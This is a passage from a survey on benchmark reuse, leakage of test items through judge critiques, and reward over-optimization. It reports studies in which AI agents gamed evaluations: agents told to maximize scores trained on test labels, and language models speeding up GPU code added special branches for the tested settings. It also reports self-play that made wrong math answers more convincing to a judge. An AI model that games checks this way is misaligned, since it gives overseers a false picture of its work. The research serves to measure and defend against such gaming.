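A critique can include what the generator should change as well as how well it did. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyze a generator that has to find a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $m$ options for each step. The table shows how the difficulty grows by their measure, with an example of five steps and ten options for each step.

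| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $m^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $mL$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

People use critiques because of this efficiency. But if the critiques describe hidden test items, the generator can learn the peculiarities of those items just as efficiently.

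The counting bound must hold for the worst possible critique. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $100{,}000^{200}$ possible critiques of up to 200 tokens. One critique can therefore convey about 2,300 nats, or 3,300 bits, which is enough to give the answers to 3,300 yes/no items. To guarantee a generalization gap of at most 5 points, the bound requires about 461,000 items after one critique, compared with 877 after one yes/no reply. With 10,000 items, the guarantee covers critiques of at most four tokens.

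### How much of a critique is about the hidden items

Most of those texts are gibberish, and most of what a sensible critique contains is about the submission. A remark that a heading overlaps a menu tells the generator about its own page. What matters for the generalization gap is how much the critique reveals about the reused set to someone who already has the submission. For a critique $C$, a submission $f$ and a reused set $S$, this is the conditional mutual information

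$$I(C;S\mid f)=H(C\mid f)-H(C\mid f,S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is how unpredictable the critique is to a reader who knows the submission but not the items. The second is what remains unpredictable once the reader also knows the items, such as the judge's random choice of words. In later rounds, both terms also take the earlier transcript as known, and the leaks from successive rounds add up.

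Russo and Zou's bound guarantees an average gap within 5 points if there are about 200 items for every nat leaked. If the judge writes its critique from the submission and a rubric, without access to any hidden items, the critique leaks nothing about those items, however long it is. The generator can still learn the judge's preferences from it, which affects the proxy gap. If the judge writes the critique from the submission and one whole-point score, the critique cannot reveal more about the items than the score does, which is at most 4.6 nats, so about 920 items are enough.

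A judge that reads the hidden items while writing could reveal much more. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure how predictable model-written text is by its *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If a reader without the items faced 1.2 plausible choices per token, a 200-token critique could leak at most 36 nats, and 7,300 items would be enough. With two choices per token, the figures are 139 nats and about 28,000 items.

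A developer can't just calculate the branching factor from the judge's output probabilities, because those depend on the full prompt, including any hidden items. A judge that always writes the same critique for the same items has a branching factor of 1 by this method, but its critique could still contain the whole answer key.

### Measuring the leak

For a first critique, a developer could measure the leak by giving the same judge the same submission with many other sets of items from the same source. The developer would divide the probability of the actual critique under the real items by its average probability under the other sets. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over many critiques, estimates the leak. Later rounds are harder to measure because the other sets must also be consistent with the earlier feedback.

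A guessing test would take less work. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while trying to hide a secret, and a reader then guessed which of two candidates was the secret. For four models, the reader was right 70–79% of the time, against 50% by chance. A similar test for critiques would show a reader the submission, the critique and two items, only one of them from the reused set. Even slight success would matter if it held for every item. On 10,000 independent items, 55% accuracy would imply a leak of at least 50 nats, the largest leak for which a set of this size can guarantee an average gap of at most 5 points. The test gives only a lower limit on the leak, because a better reader might guess more items correctly.

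Audits for obvious giveaways find less. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), an LLM auditor checked written feedback from teacher models to a student model on two sets of problems. At most 5% of the replies leaked confidential information that made the problem trivial. At 5%, 50 rounds of feedback would still contain two or three such leaks. An audit can also miss indirect hints. In an example from *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), feedback on a matching question never stated the answer but explained enough pairings to leave only one option.

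Leaked information causes overfitting only if the generator uses it. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, make this precise with a Bayes factor $B(x)$, which says how much more common item $x$ is likely to be in the reused set, given the transcript, than in the population. If $s_f(x)$ is the next submission's score on item $x$, its expected generalization gap is

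$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(s_f(X),\,B(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is a random fresh item. Suppose critiques reveal that geometry problems make up 15% of the reused set but only 10% of the population. A revision that passes 70% of all kinds of problems has no expected gap. One that passes 90% of geometry problems and 70% of the rest scores 73% on the reused set and 72% on fresh items, a gap of 1 point. To find the true effect of critiques, a developer would therefore have to measure how the generator's revisions respond to what leaked, as well as the leak itself.

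Experiments on prompt optimization show one way to use detailed feedback while limiting this leak. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, revise its own instructions after reading examples of its work. The examples came from a training set, and a separate calibration set of 98 to 150 items supplied only scores for choosing among the revisions. Over 45 runs on five datasets, the gain on the calibration set exceeded the gain on unseen test items by 2.0 points on average. This gap averaged about zero when the model read only its failures and 3.6 points when it read no examples, so reading examples did not by itself widen the gap.

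Zhou and Cheng caution that this difference is not a direct measure of overfitting, since it also reflects chance and how hard each set is. Averages for single datasets ranged from −2.7 to 7.7 points. *GEPA* (2025), the prompt optimizer that inspired their search method, also gives some reason for optimism, because its results suggest that instructions written from detailed feedback can generalize better than prompts built from worked examples.

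## How much overfitting appears when benchmarks are reused in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few public test sets for many years, far past the point where the counting bounds guarantee accurate scores. Two large checks in 2019 found little sign that the progress measured on those sets was false, as much of it would be if the worst case were typical. Results from newer experiments with AI agents are harder to reconcile, because one found almost no overfitting and another found failures in nearly a third of cases.

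### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling procedures. They then ran a wide range of published models on the old and new sets.

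Every model did worse on the new images, with scores falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking barely changed, and none of the 15 models listed in the main results moved by more than three places.

The stable ranking is the evidence against overfitting. Later models had more chances to adapt to the old images, so overfitting should have shrunk their lead over earlier models on new ones. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. All the models' scores fell together, which suggests that the new images were harder.

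Harder images would produce the slopes above 1 even if newer models generalized no better than older ones. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and a harder test set lowers every skill by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the strongest and weakest classifiers listed scored 98.4% and 85.6% on the original test set. Lowering both scores by 0.45 on the scale of the standard normal distribution predicts 95.5% and 73.0% on the new test set. The actual scores were 95.5% and 73.1%, so by this measure the newest classifiers lost no more than the oldest.

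On ImageNet the shift grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet, an early neural network, to 0.36 for the best model. This increase amounts to about 1.5 points at the top of the ranking. Adaptation could have caused it, but it would also appear if the new images varied more in difficulty.

The difficulty of the new images varied with their selection frequency, the share of crowdsourcing workers who said an image showed the named object. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images with the highest frequencies, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original ImageNet set. When they matched the original set's frequencies, models scored 11.8 points lower.

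In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to the matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Most candidate images were less clear than ImageNet's, so a high frequency for a candidate was more often due to luck. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the supposedly matched new set. After the team corrected for this bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

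Recht and colleagues had therefore made a similar mistake in their check on overfitting, by selecting images on a noisy score and then trusting that score. They also could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The correction limits how large that inflation could be on ImageNet, because it would have to fit within the remaining few points, along with every other difference between the two sets.

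### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the matching problem. The organizers usually split one test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Participants submit answers for both parts without knowing which items are in which part. The private part therefore serves as a fresh test set from the same source as the reused public part.

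*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, submissions with higher public scores also tended to have higher private scores, and the two scores were nearly equal. The average difference per competition was mostly within 2 percentage points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive.

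Five competitions had larger differences, and each had an obvious defect. One used a non-random split. Another drew its test items, about 4,000 in total, from only seven people's brain recordings. The other three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 items.

Overfitting should be worst among the top-ranked submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, this group's public and private scores differed by at most about 1 point. Of these four, the public scores were higher than the private ones in a purchase-prediction contest and lower in a speech-recognition contest.

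In the speech contest, practice was far from the worst case. Participants made 24,263 submissions against a public part of 3,171 items. With that many submissions on yes/no items, the majority-vote attack would score almost 99% without any real skill. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many separate teams shared those submissions and the task had more than two possible answers. Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, as Blum and Hardt note, so these contests provide little evidence about unlimited feedback.

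Roelofs and colleagues did find irregularities with a finer statistical test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Surprisingly large gaps were most common in the top 10% and least common among each team's first submissions. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but part of it would appear without adaptation, because choosing submissions by public score also favors those that were lucky on the public items.

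The study deliberately left out changes in rank. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences can reorder them completely, even if no score is far off. A contestant can therefore drop many places between the public and private rankings without having overfitted. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that in more recent contests, public and private scores generally move in parallel but can vary considerably.

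Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, though they note that a firm recommendation would need broader evidence. Some well-known benchmarks are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if 10,000 systems were all fixed in advance, with no adaptation to earlier scores, Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound would allow an error of 25 percentage points on 100 tasks.

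### Why ordinary reuse does so little damage

One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, models of the same accuracy would have matched on only 62%.

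If a test set happens to contain images that suit one of two similar models, it probably suits the other as well, so the comparison between them stays fair. With 85% agreement instead of 62%, the random error in the difference between two scores is smaller by more than a third. Similar models also cover less of the space of possible answers than the same number of dissimilar models would. Recht and colleagues note that researchers train models by standard methods on a fixed training set, which rules out most of the strange classifiers that an attacker would submit.

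Taking the similarity between models into account improves the statistical guarantee on benchmark scores only slightly. For 50,000 images and models with 75.6% accuracy, a standard union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 models fixed in advance will all score within 1 point of their true accuracy. Mania and colleagues raise this number about fourfold by accounting for similarity. But the margin of error depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, so a fourfold increase is equivalent to narrowing the margin by only about 4%.

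Similarity between models could matter more when a test set is reused adaptively. Mania and colleagues prove that if the models are similar enough, the number of exact scores a test set supports can grow with the square of its size, as it does when noise is added to the scores. But this condition covers every model the analyst might have submitted under any possible feedback, so it is much harder to check than the similarity of 66 published models.

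*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that having more classes also makes overfitting harder for an analyst who sees only accuracy scores and has no prior idea of the correct labels. In a rough extension of the majority-vote calculation, the false gain after many rounds is about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$ with two classes, $0.13\sqrt{k/n}$ with ten, and $0.0026\sqrt{k/n}$ with a thousand.

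By this calculation, the attack needs about 15,000 times as many rounds with a thousand classes as with two, even though each label takes only about ten times as many bits to write down. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settled how much overfitting the best possible attack can achieve for a given number of classes, items and queries.

Real developers have prior ideas about the labels, which weakens this protection. A good classifier can often narrow an image down to two or three plausible classes, which makes the attacker's problem almost a yes/no choice. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt tested ways of using a strong classifier to reduce this uncertainty.

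Zrnic and Hardt proposed a different explanation, based on how people use feedback. As Bertran and colleagues and Mania and colleagues describe it, the theory concerns "natural analysts", who rely mainly on recent results and cannot make arbitrary use of older ones. Such an analyst would struggle to carry out the majority-vote attack, which gives the first reply as much weight as the last. If only the last 50 replies counted, the attack could gain at most about 7 points on 1,000 yes/no items.

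Forgetting past feedback helps less when the work itself preserves the effects of that feedback. The generator in the first yes/no example above kept only its current version, but that version retained every lucky change. Agents that keep the best program and revise it accumulate lucky changes in the same way.

The last explanation is that good methods have short descriptions. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but can usually describe the resulting method in a few choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. Arora and Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description needed to rebuild the model by an expert who knows the field but nothing that researchers have learned from the test set. A short description limits overfitting for the same reason that the short note discussed earlier does. This explanation is hard to test with human researchers,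 because experts cannot forget what the field has learned since a benchmark appeared.

### Research agents on eight datasets

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents, which can be restarted with no memory of earlier work. Each agent was Claude Opus running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An *explorer* wrote training code, trained a model, received the model's score on a reused set, and tried to improve that score, sometimes for several hundred rounds. A *compressor* read the explorer's records and summarized its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A *reproducer* then tried to rebuild the model from only that summary and the training data.

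The eight tasks covered tabular data, movie-review sentiment, image classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image generation, language modeling and training a reward model. Most of the reused sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, and the explorer could not open them. It had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric.

The explorers' scores on the reused sets stayed close to their scores on separate holdouts in all eight tasks. Explorers set a new best score 41 times across the runs, and in 38 of those cases a reproducer with a 32-token summary came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. Summaries of 64 tokens did no better. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out important details.

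In one language-modeling run, the explorer made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Reproducers matched its result with 16-token summaries but did clearly worse with 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and some details of the network. Reproducers that received no summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

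The 5% criterion is loose, however, when most sensible methods score about the same on a task. Without a summary, reproducers averaged 91.1% on movie reviews and 79.2% on a census task. Explorers given one-bit feedback reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so an empty summary would have met the criterion. The evidence is stronger on synthetic gene-expression data, where reproducers averaged 62% without a summary and the one-bit explorer reached 75%.

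In a separate experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did as well on the holdouts as an explorer with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Most useful changes were apparently large enough for a yes or no to reveal them. Counting transcripts, as described earlier for this kind of feedback, also gives a margin for each improvement along the way. If the judge fixes the maximum numbers of queries $T$ and improvements $K$ in advance, the error in the score of the $j$-th improvement is at most

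$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K\binom{T-1}{j-1}}{\delta}}.$$

In the earlier example of 5,000 items, 50 queries and seven improvements, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to the full 4.7 at the seventh. The guarantee covers all the improvements at once, so if the intervals around two of them do not overlap, the later model is also better on fresh items. On CIFAR-10, a sharper version of the bound placed the final model's true accuracy between 91.4% and 95.9%, compared with a measured 93.9%.

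The guarantee covers the explorer's own model under one-bit feedback, but not the explorers that saw full scores. For them, the successful summaries are only indirect evidence. In Sun and colleagues' REUSE experiment, too, accepting every higher score still produced good final systems.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximize validation performance at all costs and gave them the test examples with their labels. On five tasks they shrank the reused set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200. On two of those five, they also added wrong labels that an agent could memorize to raise its score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused set was then more than 10% better in relative terms than the score on the holdout.

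Reproducers given 128-token descriptions could not reproduce these gains. They failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints but at only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result could therefore be a warning sign of overfitting. But the agents had cheated crudely, by training on the test examples, and a short description cannot contain hundreds of images and labels. Slow overfitting through scores alone may be harder to detect, and it did not occur in these experiments.

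### GPU programs tuned to the settings tested

Gallego studied a loop in which a language model tries to speed up a program for a graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model revised the current best program, and the loop kept the revision if it scored higher.

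The score combined the program's speed in three test settings, usually three problem sizes, and was zero if any answer was wrong. The model received the speed and correctness for each setting. After the last round, the final program ran once in a setting not used in the search.

In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program in the tested settings. In 16 of those runs, the gain disappeared in the unseen setting. Ten of the 16 programs ran slower there than the starting program, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers. The other 37 were still faster, some by a large margin in settings very different from those tested. The observed failure rate is 30%, but with only 53 such runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20% and 43%, even if the runs were independent.

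Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

- **Tuning for a recognized setting (9 cases).** Most of these programs checked which setting they were running in and used fast code only for the ones in the test. On a step of a cryptographic proof system, Opus wrote a special path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree in the test. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original there, but at 0.9 times its speed with degree 3 and different arithmetic.
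- **Errors in code that never ran during the search (2 cases).** A Gemini program was 36.5 times as fast in the tested settings, but a wrong constant in an untested branch made its answers wrong in the new one.
- **A strategy that suited the test data (3 cases).** Another Gemini program was 6.9 times as fast on evenly spread data. When most of the data fell into a few groups, the gain shrank to 2%.
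- **No room for improvement (2 cases).** The hardware was already at its limit in the unseen setting, so a sound program could not show a gain.

An LLM assigned these causes from the code and test records, and Gallego reviewed them. A second LLM, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The hardest distinction to make was between a strategy that suits the data and a harmless shortfall.

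The instructions for three cryptography tasks had accidentally named the unseen setting used in the final check, and several winning programs passed by including a special branch for it. Gallego reran these tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the unseen setting removed. With the original instructions, four of the nine programs had a branch for the disclosed setting. None of those four model-and-task pairs produced such a branch after the setting was removed.

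One program in the second group did have a branch for the unseen setting, although nobody had disclosed that setting. GPT-5.5 had included a standard size that it could have known from public documents. But it tuned the code equally well for every size, and the program passed.

The experiment shows that disclosing the setting caused the special branches, but not that it raised the pass rate. Seven of nine programs passed with the setting disclosed, and eight of nine passed with it hidden. On one task, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of 2.3 times with the setting disclosed but a slowdown with it hidden, as one would expect if disclosure helped. The other two models failed that task with the setting disclosed and passed it with the setting hidden. With one run in each condition, chance could explain either change.

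Most of the 30% failure rate reflects the proxy gap described above, not sampling error, because the unseen settings differed in kind from the tested ones. They had a new number system, a larger structure or a different pattern of data. The program for degree 2 was eight times as fast on degree 2, and new inputs of that degree would have confirmed it. Its score was wrong only as a measure of general speed, which the task instructions asked for. Bertran and colleagues' holdouts, by contrast, came from the same source as their reused sets, so they measured the generalization gap.

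### What separates the two results

The two groups of experiments differed in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| | Research agents, normal conditions | Research agents pushed to overfit | GPU program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the test | Replies only | All examples and labels | Program can read the setting it runs in |
| Size of the reused set | 5,000 to 50,000 items on most tasks | 200 to 5,000 items on most tasks | Three settings per task |
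| Feedback | One score or one bit | Unrestricted | Speed and correctness in each setting |
| Instructions | Try a range of approaches | Maximize the validation score | Write code that works in any setting |
| Final check | New items from the same source | New items from the same source | A setting of a different kind |
| Result | Reused and fresh scores stayed close | 38 of 102 checkpoints more than 10% too high | 16 of 53 wins failed |

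Access has the clearest effect. On three of the eight tasks, Bertran and colleagues kept the reused set at its full size and changed only the instructions and the access, and the agents still trained on the test examples. Every exploit found in the study required direct access to those examples. In the GPU search, the programs could read their settings and benefit just from recognizing one. An image classifier also receives its test images, but it gains nothing from recognizing one unless it has the label.

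The number of items matters too. Gallego calculates that after ten rounds of one-bit feedback on three settings, the margin of error is larger than the entire range of scores. Guaranteeing accuracy to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 randomly drawn settings, or about 67,000 if the feedback consisted of full-precision speeds. But adding more settings of the same kind would not have helped, because a thousand tests that all use degree 2 provide no more evidence about degree 3 than three do.

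Less detailed feedback would probably not have prevented the special branches. The loop would have kept the program whether the evaluator reported the eightfold speed-up or only that the program was faster. The research agents showed no visible overfitting even with full scores, so reporting one bit instead of one score made little difference with thousands of hidden items. This may not hold for benchmarks that report several scores, where Allouah and Duchi showed that attacks are more effective.

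The instructions cannot explain the GPU failures, because nobody asked those models to exploit the test. The task with the degree-2 branch even prohibited hard-coding particular values. The program stayed within this rule by reading the degree when it ran and taking the fast path if the degree was 2. Among the research agents, the instruction to maximize the score always came with access to the examples, so its separate effect is unknown.

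The number of rounds does not explain the difference either. Some research agents went through several hundred rounds with little overfitting, while the GPU programs failed after 10 to 15 rounds. In one GPU run, the branch that caused the failure appeared in the fourth round.

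## How optimization exploits a judge's own errors

A developer with unlimited test items could score every round on a fresh set. This would eliminate the generalization gap and every limit on rounds described so far, but not the proxy gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat both problems as instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Overfitting is the special case in which the measure is a score on a finite sample.

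Some errors do not harm the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that a judge that adds 10 points to every score overstates quality but still ranks submissions correctly. The harmful errors are learnable ones, which reward a feature the generator can produce more often.

Suppose a generator writes $n$ independent drafts for each new prompt and submits the one the judge scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*. The judge ranks drafts correctly, except that the 5% it ranks highest are worthless. Let a draft's true quality be its percentile in the judge's ranking, or zero if it is in that top 5%. The average quality of the submitted drafts, as a share of the maximum, is then $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$.

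| Drafts per prompt | Average percentile in the judge's ranking | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 62 |
| 16 | 94 | 39 |
| 50 | 98 | 7 |

These are averages over all possible prompts, so no row has a generalization gap. If we checked the judge on ordinary drafts, we would find it right 95% of the time. Yet beyond four drafts, choosing from more drafts makes the submitted work worse while the scores keep rising.

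### Distance from the starting model

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by how far it has moved a generator's outputs from those of the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model answers a prompt with output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after optimization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

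The divergence is zero if optimization hasn't changed the model. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the optimized one always gives it, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all outputs by the judge's score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score lower than a given one. Choosing the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of an output at position $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

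$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of four drafts therefore moves the generator 0.64 nats, the best of 16 moves it 1.84 nats, and the best of 60,000 moves it only 10 nats. When outputs can tie, the formula gives an upper bound, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. For example, if a judge only passes or fails drafts and passes half of them, choosing the best of four moves the generator 0.46 nats.

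Distance also limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under this model, no method that stays within a divergence of $K$ can raise the average true reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias with divergence in place of mutual information, and Aouad and colleagues credit that work for the square root. For best-of-four, the limit is $1.13\,\sigma$, and selecting with a perfect judge would gain $1.03\,\sigma$.

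### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as optimization moves a model further from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

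The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

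Random noise in the judge can't explain the fall in true quality. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score always selects for higher true quality, though less efficiently. When quality and noise have equal variance, for instance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, which stops being true once answers are very long.

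Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, held up better under optimization. The generator's size mattered little, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so divergence is not comparable between methods. Penalizing divergence worked no better than stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. Because the gold model stood in for human raters, the experiment leaves out any errors those raters would make.

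The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### When true quality falls

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways true quality may change as optimization against a judge increases: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out more than one change of direction for best-of-n and similar methods. But it omits a condition it needs, that true quality changes direction at most once as one moves up the judge's ranking. If a judge ranks poor drafts correctly, middling drafts backwards and the best drafts correctly, quality can rise, fall and rise again.

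The judge's accuracy matters most at the top of the ranking, because best-of-n selects only from there as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the method as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are correct. Above 2, correct and wrong answers are equally common, and above 4, only 6% are correct. The judge gives correct answers higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, so most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing for this in advance by checking, on a small audit set, whether true quality still rises with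 the judge's score among the highest-ranked candidates.

A judge that merely knows too little causes a plateau instead of a fall. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The true gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization brings no more gain. With $p=1$, increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well. True quality never falls in the theory because the reward model scores every response at its best estimate of quality and treats unfamiliar responses as average, but it does fall in practice when a judge gives high scores to work it cannot assess.

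### Why distance does not determine the damage

Wahi's framework compares three ways of optimizing against a judge: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its instructions. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of $M$ points, moving a distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can widen the proxy gap by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

This guarantee is loose. In the example with the worthless top 5%, best-of-four widens the gap by 13 points, while the bound allows 56.

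The bound also doesn't show which of two methods will do more harm. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs that are equally likely at first and equally good, but the judge wrongly prefers the second. The proxy gap starts at 33 points. One method shifts probability to the first output, which moves the distribution 0.28 nats and reduces the gap to 15 points. Another shifts a little probability to the second output, which moves the distribution only 0.013 nats but increases the gap to 40 points.

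Wahi's numerical illustration compares two judges on a generator with five possible outputs, whose average true quality starts at 0.31. The first judge overrates two poor outputs that the generator rarely produces. Choosing the best of four drafts under this judge shifts the generator's output distribution by 0.57 nats and doubles true quality to 0.62. The second judge overrates the worst output, which the generator already produces half the time. Best-of-four under this judge shifts the distribution by 0.49 nats, and true quality falls to 0.05. With more drafts, quality under the first judge peaks at 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10, as the rare outputs begin to appear in almost every batch.

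Limiting how far a model can move from its starting point helps against errors that are rare in the starting model's work, but it does little against errors that are already common there.

### Zhou's self-play experiments

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a proxy gap as it grew during the training of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of a run's two iterations, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without access to the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones.

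Zhou checked the results with a *hidden anchor*, an exact comparison of each final answer with the known solution. No judge saw the anchor, and training did not use it. The check covered 1,319 questions that were also absent from training, so the difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy estimates only the proxy gap.

Self-play raised the pass rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The proxy gap between the two grew from 51 points to 74 on average over three runs. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate, with a tidy layout and faulty arithmetic.

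To find the cause, Zhou repeated the training with exact match as the reward instead of the judge's verdict. The judge's pass rate tracked accuracy, which rose by 3 points. The training method therefore inflated the pass rate only when it rewarded the judge's approval. In a longer run of five iterations, the pass rate settled at about 90%, and accuracy on a subset of 128 questions did not change significantly.

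The gap has a ceiling. If a fraction $a$ of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the correct answers and $w$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{pass rate}-\text{accuracy}=(1-a)\,w-a\,(1-t)\le 1-a.$$

The inequality follows from arithmetic, since no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. The finding is that self-play came close to that ceiling when accuracy was low, as the next table shows in percentage points.

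| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no written reasoning | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| 8B model, no written reasoning | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 4B model, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
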